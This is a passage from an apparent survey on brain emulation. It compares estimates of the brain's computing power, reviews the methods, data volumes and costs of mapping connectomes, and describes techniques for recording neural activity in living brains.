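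*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) reaches a very different conclusion, that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. It starts from a modelled maximum of 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second and assumes that each erases 128 bits, as if the brain worked with 64-bit numbers. This gives a minimum of 2.37 watts, close to the 3 watts it assigns to computing and communication. Nothing measured at synapses suggests 64-bit precision. With 8-bit numbers, the minimum would be 0.3 watts, a tenth of the assigned power.

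*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that the cortex performs 1.2 × 10^21 elementary operations per second. The estimate assumes that the energy for spikes is used exactly at Landauer's limit and that the operations are protons tunnelling inside ion channels. Dividing power by Landauer's limit can't test this hypothesis about the mechanism.

### The energy needed to move a spike

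Merkle used the energy cost of a mechanism the brain is known to have. Many axons are wrapped in an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and spikes jump from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which then has to recharge like a capacitor:

energy per jump = ½ × capacitance × voltage² = ½ × (9 × 10^-13 farads) × (0.11 volts)² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

He allowed 10 watts for useful signalling, enough for 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he started from the roughly 100 milliseconds a person takes to recognise an image. In that time a signal can cross at most 100 synapses, at a millisecond each, and probably travels about 100 millimetres. That is one synapse per millimetre, so the brain can perform about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

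The conversion is the weak step. It counts the synapses a signal crosses one after another, but an axon branches and reaches many synapses at once. With one synapse per millimetre, a neuron with 1,000 outgoing synapses would need a metre of axon. At that length, the axons of 86 billion neurons would fill about 68 litres if they were a thousandth of a millimetre thick, but a brain has a volume of about 1.5 litres.

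A calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, which Sandberg reports, doesn't need the conversion. Meier used 10^-14 joules for each synaptic transmission and 10^-10 joules for each spike. A brain with 10^15 transmissions and 10^11 spikes per second would spend 10 watts on each, for a total of 20 watts, which is its whole supply. Since much of the supply goes to other things, the true rates are probably lower. Merkle's result looks reasonable mainly because his errors partly cancel. He assumed too few synapses per millimetre of axon, but left out the energy used at the synapses.

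### Is the brain close to its physical limits?

In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain's energy use is within roughly a factor of ten of the minimum for a machine of its size. He sets this minimum much higher than Landauer's because he thinks a useful machine has to do far more than erase one bit per spike. The brain could therefore be close to his minimum even if a spike uses 90 billion times Landauer's.

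He begins with reliability. A bit held with energy E flips by accident with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). At Landauer's minimum energy, this probability is 50%, which makes the bit useless. It falls to around 2% at about five times the minimum, and to below one in 10^16 at 54 times.

He then adds the energy used by wiring. He treats a wire as a row of tiles one nanometre long, each of which needs about 10^-19 joules to pass on a bit. The brain has about 10^18 nanometres of wiring carrying an average of 10 bits per second, so signalling needs about 1 watt. He compares each synapse to an analogue multiplier with 8-bit precision, which needs about 100,000 charge carriers to rise above the noise and uses about 10^-15 joules per operation. At 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, synapses add 0.1 to 1 watt. The total isn't far below the 10 watts he allows for the brain.

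In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking these claims in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. A commenter asked how the brain could be anywhere near the limit when a single spike irreversibly moves thousands of ions and about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that the large number of particles gives it precision. The commenter didn't think this explained why so many were necessary.

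The minimum energy for synapses depends heavily on the choice of 8 bits. The number of carriers in Cannell's formula grows as 2 to the power of twice the number of bits, so 8 bits requires about 65,000 carriers and 5 bits about 1,000. If 5 bits is enough, the minimum energy falls by a factor of 64. The measurements of synapse size mentioned earlier correspond to about 2 to 5 bits, but Cannell prefers 8 for the larger synapses, partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well.

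The wiring argument has held up less well. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, disputed it in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports his objection that a short wire isn't a chain of separate bits. When the voltage rises at one end of a 100-micrometre wire, it rises along the whole wire almost at once, so no bits are copied from tile to tile and there is no Landauer cost for copying them.

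Another entrant calculated the losses in a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. With 1 watt of input, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, far below the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as a lower bound. The example shows that the bound isn't a law of physics, but not that a brain could do as well, because a cable is much thicker than an axon and doesn't work by pumping ions. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became much more sceptical and called the tile model "likely invalid".

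The dispute over the brain's efficiency matters less for FLOP/s estimates than its intensity suggests. Cannell gets his 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second by counting synapses, so his figure is another mechanistic estimate. The brain could also be very efficient at what it does and still do a lot that a machine with the same abilities could skip.

### Inferring computing from communication

The communication method estimates how much information the brain's parts exchange, then how much arithmetic usually goes with that much communication. AI Impacts found a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each traversed edge per second (TEPS) across eight leading supercomputers. Multiplying this ratio by its estimate of 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

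That estimate counts spikes through synapses, so applying the ratio to the brain assumes 500 to 600 FLOP per spike through a synapse, whereas Carlsmith's upper figure is 100. The ratio comes from machines in which following a link may mean fetching data from a distant memory chip. A synapse stores its weight where it uses it, which should make communication less demanding relative to arithmetic. The ratio also varies among computers, and Christiano noted that older processors did less computing per unit of communication than newer ones.

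Christiano's own version compares the brain with a single chip. He allows about 10 bits per spike, since a spike timed to the nearest millisecond within a second has about 1,000 possible positions. His rough totals, which Carlsmith didn't check, are in the table.

| Resource | Nvidia V100 | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication, bytes per second | 10^12 | 10^11 |
| Long-distance communication, bytes per second | 3 × 10^11 | 10^9 |
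| Memory, bytes | 3 × 10^10 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Power, watts | 300 | 20 |

If two machines are similar in the one respect you can measure, the best guess may be that they are similar in the others. The chip moves more data than the brain, so this reasoning puts the brain at no more than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s. But if you compare memory instead, it takes 3,000 to 30,000 such chips to match a brain, and together they perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The argument is weak evidence because its result changes by a factor of up to 30,000 depending on whether you compare communication or memory.

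### Memory and bandwidth

The memory figures in the table assume one byte per synapse. At the 4.7 bits per synapse that Bartol and colleagues measured, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses hold about 60 to 600 terabytes. A general-purpose computer would also have to record which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so the wiring diagram could need several times more memory than the weights unless the program compresses it. Learning rules that store several variables at each synapse would add to the total.

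People may use only a small part of the brain's storage capacity to remember things. Sandberg cites a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that a person may learn only about a gigabit, or 125 megabytes, in a lifetime. If that is roughly right, a machine might store what a person knows in far less memory than a copy of the synapses would need.

If a program does store every weight, memory bandwidth can limit its speed long before arithmetic does. Storing 10^14 weights at one byte each would take about 3,300 V100 chips, each holding 3 × 10^10 weights. A chip takes 0.03 seconds to read its whole memory once, but only 0.0003 seconds to do one FLOP per weight. The processors would therefore be idle 99% of the time, and the model could update about 33 times a second instead of 3,300. Reading only the weights of synapses that have just received a spike would help a great deal, but chips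 fetch scattered data much more slowly than long continuous blocks.

The usual remedy is to use each weight many times once the chip has fetched it, so Cannell expects a cluster of about 1,000 GPUs that can hold one brain-sized network to run about 1,000 copies of it at once rather than one copy 1,000 times faster. Moving the data also takes energy. He calculates that reading 10^15 bits across 3 centimetres of chip takes 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The disputed tile model doesn't affect this much, because the energy figure he uses is at the upper end of what wires in real chips need.

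### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, presses about 10 keys a second, and each letter of English adds only about one bit because the letters before it make it fairly predictable. Over 80 years, 10 bits per second comes to about 3 gigabytes. Christiano's figure for communication inside the brain is equivalent to about 10^12 bits per second, a hundred billion times the rate for behaviour.

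The number of bits in an answer is a poor guide to the work needed to find it, so a low bit count doesn't show that a very slow computer could replace a brain. Choosing one of 30 legal chess moves conveys about 5 bits, yet Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second to make a good choice. The contrast does leave room for Sandberg's suggestion that an AI designed from scratch could work mainly with high-level representations and skip most of the neural firing beneath them. Nobody can say how much it could skip without understanding how the brain gets from neural firing to those representations.

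### The four methods together

| Method | FLOP/s | Starting point | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 | Signals at synapses and firing of neurons | The necessary level of detail is unknown |
| Functional | 10^12 to 10^20 | Machines that do the work of the retina or visual cortex | No reliable way to scale up to the whole brain |
| Limit | Ceilings from 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | The brain's energy supply | The brain's operations may not resemble FLOPs |
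| Communication | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Data movement in chips and supercomputers | Ratios found in computers may not apply to brains |

Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight. He concludes that, given the right software, it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a human brain does, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He also gives probabilities for the minimum FLOP/s needed to run a working brain model that has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each doing roughly what the original does.

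| FLOP/s needed for such a model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% |
| Above 10^21 | 5% |

The first two rows add up to 45%, so by these numbers 10^15 is slightly more likely to fall short than to be enough. This is consistent with his main conclusion, which allows for machines that do the same tasks by more efficient methods.

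Carlsmith calls the estimates back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field without a consensus. He didn't try to find a representative sample of experts. Some were recommended by others he had spoken to, and all had to be willing to discuss the question. He thinks this selection plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower figures. Since expert opinion is one of his main reasons for trusting the mechanistic range, any such bias could matter quite a lot.

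Estimates published since his 2020 study still differ widely. Cannell gives 10^14 to 10^15, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* gives 10^16, and *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gives 6 × 10^18. One reason his 2020 study gave for taking the range from 10^17 to 10^21 seriously was that Beniaguev's team needed a large network to imitate a single neuron. That reason is now weaker, because the smaller ELM neuron lowers the estimate from the top of the range to near the bottom.

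## Mapping the brain's wiring

Researchers can estimate the brain's computing power from just a rough count of its synapses, but to copy a brain or work out what its circuits do, they also need to know which neurons those synapses connect. A map of this wiring is called a connectome. Researchers have made complete ones for worms and fruit flies, but the largest pieces they have mapped in mice and humans are about a cubic millimetre each.

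The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, a fifth of the smallest detail an ordinary light microscope can resolve. Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracing them requires images with voxels (3D pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres wide. Nearly every connectome so far has therefore come from electron microscopes.

### From a brain to a stack of images

As they kill the animal, researchers pump a fixative through its brain to lock the tissue in place. Then they take out the brain, stain it with osmium or another heavy metal so that cell membranes stand out, and embed it in plastic. The chemicals soak in slowly and give reliable results in pieces about 1 millimetre thick, so researchers have to cut larger brains into slabs first, which gets harder as the brains get bigger. If the plastic soaks in unevenly, the knife used in the next step won't cut smoothly.

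*From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to slice and image a block of brain tissue. One is to cut it into sections, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick, collect them on tape and image them afterwards. Some sections get damaged or lost, but the rest can be imaged again. The other is to scan the top of the block, remove the scanned layer with a knife or an ion beam, and repeat. Each layer is gone after one scan, so a bad image can't be retaken. Ion beams can remove layers as thin as 5 nanometres, although the surface may become uneven in a deep block.

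Both approaches destroy the brain because electrons can't form a sharp image of anything deep inside solid tissue. They either pass through a very thin slice or bounce off the surface. The fixative has already killed every cell, so researchers who want to know how the neurons behaved have to record their activity beforehand.

Software then lines up each image with its neighbours. If two images are slightly misaligned, a thin axon in one can end up opposite a different axon in the next. The best programs have cut misalignments to 0.06% of image pairs. At that rate, an axon 1 millimetre long, which crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, would still pass through about 30 misalignments.

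### Tracing and proofreading

Neural networks identify which voxels belong to the same cell. One popular type, the flood-filling network, starts at a point inside a neuron and spreads outwards until it reaches the membrane. Sometimes it stops too early and splits one neuron into pieces. It can also leak through a faint membrane and merge two neurons, so each appears to have the other's connections.

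Correcting these errors by hand, known as proofreading, accounts for more than 95% of a project's cost, according to E11 Bio (2024), a research organisation that develops brain-mapping tools. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that proofreading the nearby axon branches of one mouse pyramidal neuron takes 40 hours, or $400 of work at $10 an hour. Pyramidal neurons are among the hardest cells to trace, and fly neurons take far less time. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports about 44 person-years of proofreading for 166,691 neurons from a male fruit fly, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year.

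Even this map is missing many connections. In it, 94% of the sites that send signals belong to a proofread neuron, but only 42% of the sites that receive them do. Both ends belong to proofread neurons in only 40.1% of the 312 million connections the software detected. That is why Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announced the same map, gives a smaller total of 125 million. About 18% of the connections the software reports are false, and it misses about 19% of the real ones.

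The gaps are less harmful than they may appear from these figures, because strongly connected neurons share many synapses and the map is unlikely to miss all of them. If each synapse independently had a 40% chance of being in the map, a pair of neurons joined by ten synapses would appear unconnected only 0.6% of the time, compared with 60% for a pair joined by a single synapse.

### Expansion microscopy, X-rays and barcodes

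Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, makes small structures visible by enlarging the tissue. Researchers embed a thin slice of brain in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue with it, usually by 4 to 16 times in each direction. At 16 times, a 50-nanometre axon becomes 800 nanometres wide, which is large enough for a light microscope to resolve.

The main advantage of light microscopes is that they can also show fluorescent labels attached to particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 method called LICONN, which traced neurons in mouse tissue about as accurately as electron microscopy does. Labels in the same images distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses and revealed gap junctions, which are hard to find with electron microscopes. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would need about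 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 years for a fast electron microscope. However, LICONN used fairly cheap standard equipment, and faster light microscopes could match the electron microscope's speed. Uneven swelling of the tissue is a more basic problem, since it distorts the wiring.

X-rays pass through thick tissue, so researchers can image several cubic millimetres at a resolution of about 30 nanometres without cutting thin sections. They can then examine the same piece by another method. But finer detail requires a higher dose of radiation, which damages the sample. X-ray imaging also generally requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and many researchers compete for time on these machines. One consortium aims to image a whole human brain with X-rays at 300 nanometres. That is six times the width of the thinnest axons,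 so the result wouldn't be a connectome.

Molecular barcodes could make tracing errors less serious. A virus carries genes into the neurons, and each neuron produces a random combination of marker proteins, which spread along its branches. If a damaged section breaks an axon in two, software can match the pieces by their markers. With 25 markers, each present or absent, there are 2^25, or about 34 million, combinations, so in a brain of 80 billion neurons, about 2,400 would share each one. But Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons, or one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. Software could often tell the other neurons with matching barcodes apart by their positions.

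The hard part is getting barcodes into nearly every neuron and all along its branches. One of the better viruses for delivering them through the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. A related technique uses RNA strands as barcodes and reads them by sequencing. It has shown which regions large numbers of mouse neurons send their axons to, but it can't yet map individual synapses on that scale.

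### What a wiring map leaves out

An electron microscope image shows the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. Jain and Lichtman list receptors, ion channels and neuromodulators among the things that standard connectomes mostly miss. If the receptors are unknown, it can be hard to tell even whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. Glutamate, for example, usually excites neurons in mammals but often inhibits them in flies. Software can partly fill this gap by predicting neurotransmitters from the images. FlyWire, the project that mapped a female fly's brain, has assigned a main neurotransmitter to most of its neurons this way.

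Wiring maps also lack direct measurements of synaptic strength. Researchers can estimate it from the size of a synapse or the number of synapses between two neurons, but the image doesn't directly show how likely a synapse is to release neurotransmitter or how its receptors respond. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that it was unclear how much about synaptic strength could be inferred from shape. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

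A connectome also records one animal's wiring at one moment. It doesn't show how the connections change with experience, so anyone building a model from it would have to get the learning rules from other experiments.

### What researchers have mapped

| Map | Published | Volume | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*), nervous system | 1986 | Under 0.01 mm³ | About 300 | About 5,000 chemical synapses |
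| Human, piece of temporal cortex | 2024 | About 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | About 150 million |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | About 0.02 mm³ | 139,255 | Over 50 million |
| Mouse, piece of visual cortex | 2025 | About 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | 523 million |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 0.082 mm³ | About 166,700 | 312 million detected |

The female fly's volume comes from *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). The two fly totals aren't directly comparable, because the projects counted synapses differently. In the male fly, 46 million sending sites connect to the 312 million receiving sites, so one sending site typically contacts several cells.

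John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues spent about a decade on the first worm connectome, tracing the neurons by hand and combining images from several animals. In 2021 researchers finished mapping eight worms after two years of work, which Jain and Lichtman count as a forty-fold speedup. They also warn that, forty years after the first map, nobody has fully explained how the worm's roughly 300 neurons, together with its genes and development, produce its behaviour.

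FlyWire published its map of the female fly brain in October 2024. The male map also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, still joined to the brain by an intact neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to produce the images, and the final paper appeared in September 2026, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Another team, at Harvard and Princeton, had published a map of a brain and nerve cord with about 160,000 neurons that June, according to Finch's *Scientists mapped a fruit fly's 160,000 neurons*.

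Maps of several flies let researchers compare individuals. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male's neurons to cell types in earlier fly maps, so a map of one fly is a good guide to the cell types in others. Nobody has measured how much the wiring varies between mice, which would require several mouse connectomes.

Researchers have several times imaged a whole larval zebrafish brain in enough detail to see synapses. As of late 2025, software had traced the cells and people were still proofreading the tracings. The fish is a useful next step because it is a vertebrate, and its brain is small and transparent enough for researchers to record much of its activity before they map it.

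The mouse piece, from the MICrONS project, is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and people have fully proofread only about 1,700 of its neurons. The human piece, mapped by Shapson-Coe and colleagues, is less than a millionth of a human brain, and people have fully proofread only about 100 of its 16,000 neurons. Current projects in mice aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of the brain.

These two pieces also provide a rough check on the synapse counts used in the computing estimates. Dividing synapses by neurons gives about 4,400 per neuron in the mouse and 9,400 in the human, both within the usual range of 1,000 to 10,000. These ratios are approximate because many of the synapses belong to neurons whose cell bodies lie outside the piece. Both pieces come from the cortex, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

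### How much data a whole brain would produce

With 10-nanometre voxels, a millimetre is 100,000 voxels long, so a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels. At one byte each, that is a petabyte. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take half an exabyte (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes), and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take 1.2 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes per voxel, which doubles both figures. The human total would then be 2.4 zettabytes, about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025, which they estimate at roughly 16 zettabytes.

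One AI method compresses the images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes. Storing only the wiring, meaning the strengths and addresses of all the synapses in a human brain, would take 0.5 to 5 petabytes, at most about 1/500,000 the size of the uncompressed images.

A project could therefore avoid most of the storage by extracting the wiring and deleting the images as it went, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggested. But a detail nobody thought to extract may later turn out to matter, and the brain would no longer exist to be scanned again. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend keeping enough of the raw data from early whole-brain maps to show the structures inside cells.

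### What a whole brain would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish work cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of their findings, projects that the cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030. The table multiplies these figures by the number of neurons in each brain.

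| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost about as much as a very large scientific project, and a human one would be unaffordable. At $1 per neuron, a rich government could afford a human connectome.

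The $100 figure is probably too low for mammals, because their neurons are larger. The male fly map covers about 490 cubic micrometres of tissue per neuron, compared with about 7,100 in a mouse brain and 14,000 in a human brain. The Wellcome Trust separately estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200 to $300 million to image and $7 to $21 billion to proofread, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Proofreading alone would therefore cost $100 to $300 per neuron.

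Proofreading is also the cost that could fall fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2025 AI system called PATHFINDER that made proofreading 84 times as productive on high-quality images. If it did equally well across a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome figure would fall to between $83 million and $250 million. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, E11 Bio hopes to do better with barcodes and aims to deliver a mouse connectome in five years for $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron.

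Lowering the cost to $1 per neuron would require much cheaper microscopy as well as better proofreading software. The Wellcome estimate for imaging alone is $3 to $4 per mouse neuron, so the total would be too high even if proofreading were free. Scaling that estimate up by volume gives a cost of roughly $500 to $700 billion to image a human brain. The cost per neuron took about 40 years to fall 165-fold, and reaching $1 by 2030 would require another hundredfold drop in a few years.

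### The scanning plan of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report included a rough plan for scanning a human brain. A thousand machines, each working ten times as fast as the best prototype of the time, would cut the brain into 50-nanometre sections and mount them on tape in 3.5 years. A full set of images, with voxels of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, would contain 1.1 × 10^21 voxels. Because the sections stay on the tape, researchers could take a coarse look first and scan only about a tenth of the tissue at full resolution. A thousand electron microscopes, each with 1,000 beams reading a million voxels a second, would finish in less than four years:

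1.1 × 10^20 voxels ÷ (1,000 microscopes × 1,000 beams × 10^6 voxels per second) = 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, or about 3.5 years

Sandberg and Bostrom thought a 1,000-beam microscope could exist within ten years. The best current machines have only 91 beams, but each beam is about 40 times as fast as they assumed. In short bursts, a machine images 3.6 billion voxels a second, more than three times the total speed they assumed. Changing samples and other delays reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million, a tenth to a fifth of that assumed speed. At the higher rate, a thousand machines would need 17 years to scan a human brain, and buying them would cost $0.5 to $10 billion.

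The data estimate they cited, 10^9 terabytes (one zettabyte), has held up well. Their list of scanning methods did not include expansion microscopy, which appeared seven years later and gets around the resolution limit of light microscopes, which they regarded as a serious obstacle.

They also recognised that tracing would be a problem. Doing it by hand took one to two hours per cubic micrometre. Berg and colleagues needed about four seconds of human work for the same volume, because software had done most of the tracing. Even at that rate, tracing a human brain would take about 640 million person-years.

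Progress in mapping mammal brains has been slower than Sandberg and Bostrom's report implied. As a near-term goal, they proposed cutting up 10 cubic millimetres of visual cortex and tracing a circuit of about a hundred neurons through it. They thought this might take only months with the equipment then in development. In 2025, researchers were still working towards a map of that size in mice, although they aimed to trace every neuron in it.

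## Recording the activity of living brains

Two brains with identical wiring can behave differently if their synapses differ in strength, and a connectome doesn't measure strength directly. In the earlier example, neuron B fires after five spikes from neuron A if each spike adds 2, but after two if each adds 5. To find out which value is right, researchers have to record A and B while they are alive and working.

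Zanichelli and colleagues describe two uses for recordings in brain emulation. Modellers use them to set the parameters that the wiring doesn't determine, then check the model's predictions against recordings they didn't use to build it. An ideal recording would capture every spike of every neuron for as long as the experimenter wanted, and every existing method falls far short of that.

| Method | What it measures | Finest detail | Speed | What it requires |
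|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Oxygen in the blood | Thousands of neurons | About 10 seconds | Lying still in a scanner |
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Millions of neurons | 1 to 4 milliseconds | Electrodes on the scalp |
| Functional ultrasound | Blood flow | Dozens of neurons | About 1 second | Usually a window in the skull |
| Implanted electrodes | Voltage beside neurons | Single neurons | Under 1 millisecond | Surgery |
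| Calcium imaging | Calcium entering neurons | Single neurons | 1 to 30 images a second | Surgery and added genes |
| Voltage imaging | Voltage across the membrane | Single neurons | Hundreds of images a second | Surgery, strong light and added genes or dyes |

### Recording from outside the neurons

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, because active neurons use more oxygen and the body sends extra blood to replace it. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, and a simple division gives the average number of neurons in a voxel of one cubic millimetre:

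86 billion neurons ÷ 1.2 million mm³ ≈ 72,000 neurons per mm³

This average is too high for most of the brain, because about 69 billion of the neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up a tenth of the volume. The other 17 billion occupy about 1.08 million cubic millimetres, or about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. Researchers found roughly the same density in the mapped piece of human cortex. At that density, a voxel 3 millimetres wide contains over 400,000 neurons. The finest whole-brain scans that Zanichelli and colleagues list for a 7-tesla machine (tesla is the unit of magnetic field strength) have voxels 0.56 millimetres wide, each containing about 2,800 neurons.

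Blood also responds slowly. The signal takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so more than 20 spoken words can influence one image of a listener's brain.

Electroencephalography (EEG) is much faster. Electrodes on the scalp measure voltages 250 to 1,000 or more times a second, but the skull blurs the signals over a centimetre or so, and those from deep in the brain mostly fade before they reach the surface. A blink can produce a signal 10 to 100 times larger than the brain's own.

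Functional ultrasound bounces sound off moving red blood cells. It can resolve about a tenth of a millimetre, and a cube of mouse cortex that size contains around 90 neurons. Some probes can reportedly image over 30% of the human brain's volume. But bone weakens the sound badly, and the method still measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity by about a second. Researchers have engineered air-filled proteins that reflect ultrasound differently when calcium rises, which would measure neural activity more directly. So far these proteins take 3.5 seconds to reach half their full signal.

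### Recording single neurons

An electrode close to a neuron picks up the voltage of each spike. The best silicon probes, such as Neuropixels, carry hundreds of recording sites along a thin shank, and experimenters using several probes at once have recorded a few thousand neurons in animals. Recordings in people capture far fewer neurons. In one study, surgeons inserted Neuropixels into eight patients during brain operations and recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Older electrode grids have kept working in patients for years, but they typically record well under 150 neurons whose spikes can be clearly told apart.

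Calcium imaging records far more cells. Researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium binds to it, then watch for the glow through a microscope, since calcium rushes into neurons when they fire. The record is about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, at one to ten images a second. At that speed, several spikes can blur into a single flash. Mice in the largest recordings have their heads fixed in place. Microscopes light enough for a mouse to carry as it moves can record only about a thousand neurons.

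Voltage imaging uses indicators that respond directly to membrane voltage, so it can record individual spikes and smaller voltage changes that don't trigger one. It has recorded tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish. The indicators sit in the thin membrane instead of filling the cell, and their brightness changes by only 2% to 50% for a change of 100 millivolts, while the brightness of calcium indicators can change by more than 1,000%. Experimenters compensate for the weak signal with stronger light, which damages the cells and usually limits a session to minutes.

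All these methods mostly miss the brain's chemical signals. Glowing sensors exist for about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, out of hundreds.

### How close anyone has come to a whole brain

Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90% of the neurons at once. By that standard, no method had recorded a whole brain at single-spike resolution in any animal when their report came out in 2025. The closest recordings covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, usually with calcium imaging too slow to separate spikes. Recording a million neurons would cover about 1.4% of a mouse brain, and recording 100 would cover about one in every 860 million neurons in a human brain.

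By one estimate, the effective bandwidth of recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Effective bandwidth is the number of neurons recorded multiplied by the samples taken from each per second, capped at 200. The record for mice is at most 10 million samples a second, while recording a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion, or 1,400 times as many. If bandwidth kept growing at the same rate, closing that gap would take about 27 more years.

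### Switching neurons on and off

Even a complete recording could leave the causes of neural activity unclear. If neurons A and B always fire together, A might be driving B, or a third neuron might be driving both. Recording for longer won't necessarily help, because the two may never fire separately in normal life. If B keeps firing after an experimenter silences A, then A was not what kept B active. The experimenter can also force A to fire while nothing else changes, to test whether A can make B fire.

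In optogenetics, researchers add a gene for a light-sensitive channel or pump to chosen neurons, then use a flash of light to switch those neurons on or off within milliseconds. Light from an ordinary optical fibre spreads through the tissue and affects many cells, but shaped beams of infrared light can target single cells. Researchers can also push a circuit into states it would never reach by itself, which helps them distinguish between models that fit normal activity equally well.

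Testing how each neuron affects every other would be impractical even in a fly, whose 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) proposed using the connectome to choose which pairs to test, since only about 0.01% of them, or around 2 million, share a synapse. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which may not be true where neuropeptides diffuse from cell to cell.

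Optogenetics cannot currently be used for this purpose in the human brain. It would require delivering new genes to living neurons and getting light deep into the tissue, and it also raises ethical objections. Implanted stimulators and magnetic pulses from outside the skull can alter human brain activity, but they affect large groups of neurons at once.

### Heat, scattered light and damage

*Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft et al., 2013) examines the physical limits on sampling each of the roughly 75 million neurons in a mouse brain a thousand times a second.

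The first constraint is heat. They assumed that brain tissue can warm by about 2 °C for some hours without severe damage, which allows a recording device to release roughly 40 milliwatts in a mouse brain, or half a billionth of a watt per neuron. Two-photon microscopy, the usual way to image calcium below the surface, needs at least one laser pulse per neuron per image:

10^8 neurons × 1,000 images per second × 10^-10 joules per pulse = 10 watts

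That is 250 times the limit. Much brighter indicators could reduce the power to about 0.1 watts, and a very short experiment could end before the brain heated up. Marblestone and colleagues also considered neurons that produce their own infrared light when they fire, which would release only about 0.1 milliwatts. No such indicator existed, but the calculation shows that the amount of heat depends heavily on the recording method.

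Brain tissue scatters light, which limits how deep microscopes can image. Two-photon microscopes can image about 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into the cortex. Three-photon microscopes use longer wavelengths and reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres, but they heat the tissue more. Both depths are small compared with the height of a human brain, which is about 93 millimetres.

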